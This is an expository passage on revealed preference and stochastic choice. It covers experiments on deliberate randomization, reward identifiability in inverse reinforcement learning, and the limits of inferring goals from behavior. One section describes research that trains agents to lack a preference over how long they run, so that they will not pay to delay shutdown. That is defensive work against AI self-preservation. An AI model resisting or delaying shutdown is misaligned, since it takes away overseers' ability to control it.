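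| Questions | Varied at least once, repetitions far apart | Varied at least once, three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| One lottery dominated | 6% | 0% |
| One lottery clearly better | 3% | 6% |
| No obvious winner | 90% | 70% |
| Any question | 90% | 71% |

A fixed rate of slips doesn't fit these results, because it would also produce variation in the easy questions. Errors that depend only on the difference in value don't fit either. In one dominated question, the lotteries paid 98 and 103 tokens for certain, a difference of 5, and no student varied their choice. In the hard question described above, the averages differed by 5.5 tokens, and 45% of students varied their choices even when the repetitions came in a row.

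The students took a median of 7 seconds to answer a hard question the first time it appeared in a row of three. Each repetition took them about 2 seconds, roughly the time needed to move and click the mouse, so they were evidently not thinking the question through again. Agranov and Ortoleva classify 61% of students as varying their answers in both parts, in a pattern that, of the models they tested, only deliberate randomization could explain. Another 23% varied only when the repetitions were far apart, which fits changing tastes or errors. A further 6% never varied, and the rest fit none of the models.

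When the researchers asked students why they had varied their choices on a question repeated in a row, 79% gave answers that two independent coders classed as deliberate, usually mentioning hedging or diversification. Only 12% said they had changed their mind. These answers are weaker evidence than the choices, because people can invent reasons afterward and the answers didn't affect students' pay. But the choices could also be misleading if students didn't understand that only one round counted. A shorter experiment makes this misunderstanding less likely. In it, 26 Caltech students faced a single hard question three times, with stakes ten times as high, and half still varied their choices.

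Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their main result depends on the assumption that tastes stay fixed for a few seconds. Otherwise, a random utility model with a new shock for every answer could reproduce the variation. Another of their tests doesn't need this assumption. In one repetition of each question, students could pay 1 token to have the computer toss a coin between the two lotteries. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's extremeness condition, someone who maximizes expected utility would not choose even a free toss, however often their utility function changes.

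In the experiment, 29% of students paid for the coin at least once, and 24% did so in hard questions. Some of this may be noise, because 4% paid for it even when one lottery was dominated. The coin test therefore gives good evidence of deliberate randomization for a minority of students, while the evidence for the larger group relies on the assumption that tastes are stable. Students who want to randomize can do it in their heads for free, so the 29% probably understates how many do.

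The cautious tea drinker from the start of this section follows a simplified version of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' model, which Agranov and Ortoleva used to explain deliberate randomization. The model predicts that people who randomize will also tend to violate independence in Allais's examples, since both behaviors come from having several utility functions and judging each option by the one that values it least. The data show a weak link between the two, with a correlation of 0.22 for questions repeated in a row.

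Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the persistent variation and found that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load explained it. People's choices varied more when the lotteries' most noticeable features, such as their probabilities of extreme outcomes, favored different lotteries.

### Random choice as a missing preference

A person's choices may also vary because they have no settled preference between the options, which is different from being indifferent. If someone valued tea and coffee exactly equally, they would choose the tea every time if it came with a coin. Someone who finds the two drinks hard to compare may keep varying their choice even with the coin.

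Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, build this idea into a definition. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose randomly between them. Suppose that an agent always takes "tea plus a coin" over "tea", but chooses randomly between coffee and either of them. If one utility function represented these preferences, with a missing preference as a tie, then

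u(tea plus a coin) = u(coffee) = u(tea)

This contradicts the preference for the coin. The agent's preferences are incomplete, so it doesn't satisfy the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

The definition refers only to behavior, so it applies to all four of the original tea drinkers. Under it, even the weather watcher lacks a preference between tea and coffee, although they clearly prefer one of "tea on a cold morning" and "coffee on a cold morning" to the other. An observer who leaves out the weather can mistake a complete ordering of full outcomes for an incomplete ordering of drinks. The observer has to rule out hidden variables before concluding that a preference is really missing.

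Thornley and colleagues avoid that problem because they design the agents themselves. They want artificial agents that have no preference about how long they run before someone shuts them down, so that the agents won't pay to delay it. In their small grid worlds, an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the run longer. They train it over a series of runs that it can't tell apart, and reduce the reward for any length that it has already chosen often. In run i, the reward for a coin of value c is

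dᴺ⁻⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ᐟᵏ · c/m

where d is between 0 and 1, N counts earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length.

Suppose there are two runs, two possible lengths and d = 0.9, and the agent always collects as many coins as it can. The first run gives a reward of 1. The second gives 0.95 if it has the same length as the first and 1.05 if not. Alternating lengths would earn the most reward, but the agent can't tell which run it is in. If it chooses the longer length with probability p, the two lengths differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. The best policy is therefore to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as many coins as possible. In the experiments, the agents learned to do roughly this.

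No utility function over single runs represents this agent's choices. But the training reward is a fixed function of the whole series of runs, and choosing at random maximizes the expected reward. The agent has incomplete preferences if each run counts as an outcome, but its behavior fits a complete ordering if the outcome is the entire series.

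## What an observer can recover about a fixed utility

If one utility function governs all of a player's choices, an observer can combine evidence from different mornings. Suppose the odds of the lever machine vary, and set u(0) = 0 and u(10) = 1, so that only u(4) is unknown. If a player pulls when the chance of 10 coins is 50%, u(4) is at most 0.5. If the same player declines when the chance is 45%, u(4) is at least 0.45. The observer can then predict that the player will pull at 60% and decline at 30%. If the player instead declines at 60%, u(4) would have to be both at least 0.6 and at most 0.5. The observer would then have to drop the assumption that the utility function is fixed, that the player never makes mistakes, or that only coins matter.

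Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe this kind of inference in general terms. Each piece of evidence restricts the unknown reward to a set, and the observer keeps only the rewards that belong to every set. More evidence can therefore shrink the set of candidates but never enlarge it.

Usually more than one candidate utility function remains. Lazzati and Metelli recommend choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss across them. Suppose the observer knows that u(4) is between 0.45 and 0.5, and has to choose for the player between 4 coins and a machine that pays 10 with probability 0.48. Choosing the machine loses the player at most 0.5 − 0.48 = 0.02 in utility, and choosing the coins loses at most 0.48 − 0.45 = 0.03. The machine is therefore the safer choice, even though the observer doesn't know which option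 the player prefers.

### Utility functions that fit any record

The observer can't combine evidence in this way if the utility function may change every morning without restriction. Each morning, the observer can assign a utility of 1 to the action the player took and 0 to the alternative. This explains any possible record, including declining at 60% and pulling at 50%. But the observer can't use it to predict the next morning's choice, because the next function could favor either action.

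Random utility models avoid this problem by fixing the distribution that the utility functions come from, so some choice frequencies contradict them.

A fixed utility function can be just as empty if its domain is whole histories. Let h* be the player's actual record, and define

U(h) = 1 if every action in h matches h*, and U(h) = 0 otherwise

This function never changes, and the player's behavior maximizes it. But the observer can extend it to reward either pulling or declining on the next morning, so the observer can't use it to predict the player's choice. Kosoy's remark that a history-dependent reward can make any policy optimal relies on the same construction. Two options on each of a hundred mornings give 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of actions. The player produces only one, and no outcome recurs, so the observer has nothing to combine.

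The domain therefore has to be coarse enough for outcomes to repeat. A utility over coins meets this condition, because "4 coins" is the same outcome every morning. But a domain that includes only drinks is too coarse, because the person who has tea on cold mornings and coffee on warm ones then seems to contradict themselves. Adding the weather solves this, but a modeler who adds a detail after every surprising choice ends up with outcomes that are whole histories again.

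The philosopher John Broome proposed in 1991 that two outcomes should count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. By this rule, "10 coins on a Tuesday" and "10 coins on a Wednesday" are the same outcome unless something makes the day matter. The rule keeps the domain small, but applying it requires judging which preferences are rational, and an observer can't judge that from choices alone.

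### Rewards that lead to the same behavior

Suppose the domain is settled, the reward depends only on the current state and action, and the agent maximizes its expected return. Many rewards still lead to the same behavior. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the behavior. Adding a constant b to every reward doesn't change it either if the process never ends, because every policy's return rises by b/(1 − γ).

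A less obvious change is *potential shaping*. Take any bounded function Φ of the state and define a new reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′) | s, a]

On average, the added terms cancel from one step to the next:

[Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁)] + γ[Φ(s₁) − γΦ(s₂)] + … = Φ(s₀)

The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

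For example, suppose a player is either in a hall or at a machine, and can stay or walk to the other place. Let γ = 0.5, Φ(hall) = 0 and Φ(machine) = 4.

| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the machine | −0.5 | −0.5 − 0.5·4 = −2.5 |
| Stay at the machine | 1 | 1 + 4 − 0.5·4 = 3 |
| Walk back to the hall | 0 | 0 + 4 = 4 |

Under the original reward, staying at the machine forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Walking there from the hall is worth −0.5 + 0.5·2 = 0.5, which is better than staying in the hall. Under the shaped reward, staying at the machine forever is worth 6, and walking there is again worth −2.5 + 0.5·6 = 0.5. So under both rewards the player walks to the machine and stays there. But the shaped reward is highest for walking away from the machine, which this player never does, so it would be misleading to read it as a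 list of what the player enjoys.

Rewards can also depend on the next state, which allows another kind of change. Skalse and colleagues, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call it successor-state redistribution. It can replace r₁ with any r₂ that has the same average over next states:

E[r₁(s, a, s′) | s, a] = E[r₂(s, a, s′) | s, a]

For instance, the lever could pay 10 on a win and 0 on a loss, 5 on both, or 0 on a win and 10 on a loss. With even odds, all three have the same expected return of 5, just as a random reward and its mean do. The difference matters only when the odds change. If the chance of winning falls to 20%, the expected returns become 2, 5 and 8. A player who could get 4 coins by declining should then decline under the first reward and pull under the other two.

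The shaped reward in the table fails in a similar way. Suppose the door of the machine room locks, so that trying to walk back leaves the player at the machine. The player should then always stay put under the original reward, which gives 1 per step for staying and 0 for trying the door. But the shaped reward gives 4 for trying the door and 3 for staying put. The 4 was right only while walking back led to the hall. If we calculated the shaping term from the actual next state, trying the locked door would give 4 − 0.5·4 = 2, and staying put would still be better by 1. Potential shaping in this form is harmless in any environment. The error comes from averaging over next states under the old dynamics and then using that average under new ones.

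### Optimal actions and softmax policies

How much an observer can learn also depends on whether the player always takes the best action. Optimal actions provide only inequalities that the rewards must satisfy. If we know every reward in the example except the one for staying at the machine, the player's behavior shows only that this reward is at least 0.5, so it could be 1 or 100. If we know none of the rewards, they could even all be zero, because then every policy is optimal.

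A softmax policy provides much more information, because its frequencies show how much better one action is than another. With the original rewards and a noise scale of 1, the softmax player would act as follows:

| Action | Frequency when in that place | Logarithm of the frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 49.88% | −0.70 |
| Walk to the machine | 50.12% | −0.69 |
| Stay at the machine | 81.83% | −0.20 |
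| Walk back to the hall | 18.17% | −1.71 |

If staying at the machine gave a reward of 2, the player would stay there about 95% of the time. So an observer who knows the other rewards can work out the missing one from these frequencies.

When the dynamics, discount and noise scale are known, two rewards r(s, a) produce the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. An observer who knows none of the rewards in advance therefore can't distinguish between two such rewards by collecting more data from the same environment. Kang explains this theorem, which Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in econometrics and Haoyang Cao and colleagues later stated for reinforcement learning.

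*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the theorem to continuous states and actions, for runs with a fixed number of steps. In this setting, two rewards produce the same distribution of runs exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by changes to rewards that the agent has zero probability of receiving. The paper also considers rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Some weights may be impossible to learn, such as the weight on a daily allowance that the agent receives whatever it does. For the combinations of weights that do affect behavior, the squared error of the paper's method shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations.

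The right-hand column of the table is itself a reward that fits the data. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that the logarithm of a softmax policy is always a reward that fits that policy. If the reward for each action is log π(a | s), the soft value of a state is log Σₐ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0, so the future adds nothing to any action's value, and the softmax formula gives back π.

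This reward is negative for every action in the table, but it compares policies correctly. From the hall, walking to the machine and staying there has a return of −0.89, while staying in the hall forever has a return of −1.39. The difference is 0.5, the same as with the original rewards. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that such differences are always correct under the same dynamics and discount. The logarithm also correctly predicts how the player would behave if someone removed an option, such as walking back. Neither guarantee holds in general under different dynamics or a different discount.

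### Assumptions and data that narrow the set

To choose one reward from the set, the observer can assume that they know the reward for one action in each state, which econometricians call the anchor. Kang shows how to calculate the rest. Write a* for the anchor action and suppose its reward is 0. The softmax formula and Bellman's equation then give

V(s) = γE[V(s′) | s, a*] − log π(a* | s)

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s, a]

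In the example, let the anchors be staying in the hall and walking back to it. The first equation gives V(hall) = 0.5·V(hall) + 0.70, so V(hall) ≈ 1.39, and V(machine) = 0.5·1.39 + 1.71 ≈ 2.40. The reward for staying at the machine is then −0.20 + 2.40 − 0.5·2.40 = 1, and the reward for walking there is −0.69 + 1.39 − 0.5·2.40 = −0.5. Both match the original table.

Kang calls the anchor a normalization because it doesn't limit which softmax policies the model can describe. But a wrong anchor can lead to wrong predictions in a new environment. If the true reward for walking back, or trying to, is −0.5, a calculation with the anchor at 0 gives staying at the machine a reward of 1.25. In the locked room, where both actions lead to the same place, it predicts that the player will stay put 78% of the time, while the correct figure is 82%.

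van der Laan and colleagues generalize the anchor. It is enough to know the average reward in each state under some reference policy. An observer might get this average from a separate dataset in which someone recorded the rewards.

Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. According to the theorem that Kang presents, this determines the reward up to an additive constant if and only if no nonconstant Φ makes

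Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′) | s, a]

the same for every action a. The condition holds in the hall and machine example, because the two actions lead to different places. It fails for anything that the agent can't influence. If nothing the player does affects the weather, no amount of behavior reveals how much they enjoy sunshine.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, relies on this assumption. It trains a network to distinguish the expert's behavior from a learner's, and is meant to split what that network learns into a reward and a shaping term. Kang shows that, with deterministic transitions, an ideal solution recovers only the logarithm of the expert's policy, which observers can already estimate from frequencies. Separating out the reward also requires that the reward depend on the state alone, that the states be sufficiently connected, and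 that the training reach an exact solution.

Observing the same player in a second environment can replace some of these assumptions. In the locked room, the log odds of staying put over trying the door equal the difference between the two rewards. The original rewards give 1 − 0 = 1, so the player stays put 73% of the time. For any other reward that fits the first environment, the log odds are

1 − ½[Φ(machine) − Φ(hall)]

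With the shaped reward from the table, this is −1, which predicts 27%. An observer who sees 73% can conclude that Φ(machine) = Φ(hall), so only an additive constant remains unknown. This works because the change in dynamics makes the candidate rewards predict different choices. Watching the player in a second room with the same layout wouldn't help.

A player who always acts optimally would reveal less. Staying put in the locked room would show only that Φ(machine) − Φ(hall) is at most 2. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proved in 2016 that observing optimal behavior under all possible dynamics would eventually determine the reward up to scale and an additive constant. In both cases, the observer must assume that the reward stays the same when the environment changes. If the player could have a new reward in each room, the observer could learn nothing about the reward in the first room from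 data collected in the second.

### Planners and rewards

So far, the observer has known how the player turns a reward into behavior. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the environment and the person's policy π = p(R) perfectly, and wants to find the pair (p, R) that produced it.

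Without further assumptions, this is impossible. For any reward R, there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. A player who pulls the lever every morning could fit any of these descriptions:

- They want coins and choose well.
- They want to avoid coins and always choose the worst option.
- They want nothing and pull out of habit.
- They want to pull the lever for its own sake.

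An observer who wants to help the player can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously. A policy's regret is how far its expected return falls short of the best possible. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the observer adopts, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

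More environments don't solve this problem either. Given a planner p, define the reversed planner −p, which treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

in every environment. A fixed planner and a fixed reward therefore have a mirror image that makes all the same predictions. The softmax formula has the same symmetry, because reversing the signs of both the rewards and the noise scale σ leaves every frequency unchanged. Modelers rule this out by requiring σ to be positive, which amounts to assuming that people usually choose what is better for them.

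### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

It is natural to reply that the observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They then show that some useless pairs are about as simple as possible:

1. Take any pair (p, R) that fits the behavior, including the simplest one.
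2. Add a short instruction to apply p to R, which produces the policy π.
3. Add another short instruction to turn π into a new pair. For example, the new reward can be 1 for the action that π takes and 0 for every other action, with a planner that simply picks the action with the highest immediate reward.

The program for the new pair is only slightly longer than the original. A pair with a reward of zero and a planner that always outputs π is just as easy to construct. The reversed pair (−p, −R) needs only two changes of sign, so simplicity can't reliably distinguish someone's goals from their opposite.

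The meaning of "slightly longer" depends on the programming language. A language could have a one-character command for the correct pair and make every other pair very long. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore assume a reasonable language, in which the instructions above are short. That seems fair, since a language with the correct pair built in would already contain the assumption that the observer lacks.

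They also argue that the pair most people would accept is considerably more complex than the useless ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects what they will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. A useless pair only has to reproduce the behavior. People also disagree, both within and across cultures, about which choices are irrational, so an accepted pair would contain information that isn't in the behavior.

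This part of the argument is a conjecture. One could object that if people have goals and biases, the shortest description of their behavior may include them, which would make the accepted pair about as simple as the useless ones. Even then, simplicity wouldn't favor the accepted pair over the useless ones, or over the reversed pair, which would still be just as simple.

### Adding assumptions about the planner

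Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that observers need normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about rewards or rationality that behavior alone can't justify. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they evidently share some of these assumptions.

The observer could assume a limit on how badly the person chooses. Lazzati and Metelli include this among their types of evidence. The observer keeps every reward under which the return of the person's policy is within t of the best possible. For the player who always pulls, a reward of −1 per coin gives −5 on average for pulling and −4 for declining, so the player loses 1 with each pull. Assuming that the player never loses more than 0.5 per choice rules out this reward, but not a reward of −0.1 per coin, under which the loss is only 0.1. The limit is informative only if the observer also fixes the scale of the reward, and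 it never excludes a reward of zero.

A second possibility is to assume a particular kind of bias. Mindermann and Armstrong cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers preferences together with specific biases, such as discounting the near future too steeply. They also mention a method that starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the data. Such methods can work well if the assumed biases are roughly right, but otherwise repeated mistakes of another kind will look like preferences.

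Another proposal treats biases as the best use of limited mental resources in the environment where humans evolved. Mindermann and Armstrong object that this is extremely hard to do in practice and wrongly assumes that people have roughly the same goals as evolution.

The observer could also ask the player what they want. An answer like "I want coins" is a different kind of evidence, but speaking is behavior too, and a reversed planner could produce that sentence while the player wanted to avoid coins. To use what people say, the observer has to assume that they usually try to tell the truth. Few people would reject such a weak assumption, and Mindermann and Armstrong's result doesn't count against it, because the result shows only that some assumption of this kind has to come from outside the data.

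### Separating goals from beliefs

An observer can mistake a false belief for a strange goal. Rawat and Rust describe structural econometrics as an attempt to infer both preferences and beliefs from behavior. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose a way to separate the two when people compare short segments of behavior, as they often do to train AI systems.

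In the main example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid quickly. Segment A goes one step left, to the edge of the grid, and segment B goes two steps toward the treasure. If the person thinks the robot will reappear on the right after leaving on the left, they may prefer A. Suppose the treasure is worth 10 and each step subtracts 1. The person might think the robot needs one more step after A and four more after B.

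Marklund and Van Roy compare three ways of scoring a segment:

- The *partial return* adds up the rewards within the segment. A scores −1 and B scores −2, whatever the person believes about the grid.
- The *cumulative advantage* measures how much worse each action is than the best available one. This reflects beliefs, but inferring a reward from it requires the beliefs to be correct. If the grid doesn't wrap around, an observer who assumes that the person knows this will conclude that there is something valuable at the left edge.
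- The *bootstrapped return* adds the person's own estimate V of the reward still to come. A scores −1 + 9 = 8 and B scores −2 + 6 = 4.

With the bootstrapped return, the observer estimates r and V separately, and V doesn't have to be accurate. The observer can separate them because two segments that end on the same square share the same V. If the person compares a three-step route with a five-step route to that square, their beliefs about what happens next cancel out, and only the penalty for the two extra steps remains.

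Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two axioms, some pair (r, V) reproduces all of the person's comparisons between segments, and in any pair that does so, r ranks complete, infinite runs correctly. The first axiom is that a fixed reward function represents the person's preferences over these runs. The second is that the person compares segments by imagining how each would continue, using one consistent picture of the environment and of the robot's later behavior.

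In the imagined future, how often each state occurs in the long run must also not depend on the starting point. This excludes someone who thinks one segment would destroy the robot for good and the other wouldn't, although people may care most about such cases.

The method allows for false beliefs, so it is more general than methods that assume a fully informed expert. But its second axiom is an assumption about the planner, so it doesn't refute Mindermann and Armstrong. Someone who always chose the segment whose imagined future they liked less would violate this axiom, and the method would recover the reverse of their goals.

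### When the value of a prize depends on the state

As the example of the heating bill showed, beliefs and utilities can be hard to separate even in a single bet. Savage's theory derives both from a person's ranking of acts, but only with the help of state neutrality. Without that axiom, the value of an act f is

Σ P(s) k(s) u(f(s))

where k(s) is the scale of utility in state s. The ranking depends only on the products P(s)k(s). Suppose one person thinks warm and cold days are equally likely and values coins equally on both. Another thinks warm days are twice as likely, but values coins twice as much on cold days.

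| | Warm day | Cold day |
|---|---|---|
| First person: probability × scale | ½ × 1 = ½ | ½ × 1 = ½ |
| Second person: probability × scale | ⅔ × ¾ = ½ | ⅓ × 3/2 = ½ |

If utility, apart from the warm-day and cold-day scales, equals the number of coins, a ticket that pays 2 coins on a warm day and 10 on a cold day is worth ½·2 + ½·10 = 6 to both people. They also rank all other acts the same way, so if one of them satisfies Savage's axioms, so does the other. Savage's theorem assigns both people probabilities of one half only because it sets the two scales equal, and those probabilities aren't the second person's beliefs.

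Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter to Savage in January 1971. He described a man whose wife needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. The man would rather win $100 if she survives than $100 if a coin lands heads, because money would mean little to him without her. Someone who applied Savage's method would conclude that he thinks her survival is more likely than heads.

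Savage replied that a consequence should include everything that matters to the person. "$100 with my wife alive" and "$100 without her" are then different consequences, and each can have a fixed utility. The same treatment fixed the utility of an umbrella, whose value depended on the weather.

But Savage's theory also requires the person to rank acts that combine any consequence with any state. One such act would give the man "$100 with my wife alive" in the state where she dies. Savage accepted this, and was willing to contemplate her dying medically and nevertheless being restored to her husband in good health. Critics answer that nobody can offer such an act, so no observed choice can reveal how the man ranks it. Describing consequences in more detail makes a fixed utility more plausible, but it also removes the choices that Savage would use to measure it.

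Known probabilities solve part of the problem. If the state depends on a fair coin and the person accepts those odds, the observer can divide each product P(s)k(s) by ½ to find the relative scales. For states without agreed odds, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1983 asking what the person would choose if the states had certain stated probabilities. These choices are hypothetical, but the person can understand the question without imagining something impossible, such as the dead recovering. Lu's method avoids hypothetical questions by comparing choices under two sources of information.

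Even with known probabilities, bets don't reveal how much the person cares about the state itself. Add a term c(s) for this:

Σ P(s) [k(s) u(f(s)) + c(s)]

No bet on the operation changes the odds of survival, so c(s) adds the same amount to the expected utility of each and has no effect on the man's choices. The same was true of the weather when the reward depended only on the state. To learn c(s), the observer needs a choice that changes the odds. Suppose the man's utility is linear in money and he values money equally in both states. If he would pay at most $10,000 for a surgeon who raises his wife's chance of survival from 50% to 60%, her survival is worth $10,000/0.1 = $100,000 to him. To compare the lever player's moods in the same way, an observer would need to offer something that makes a bold morning more likely.
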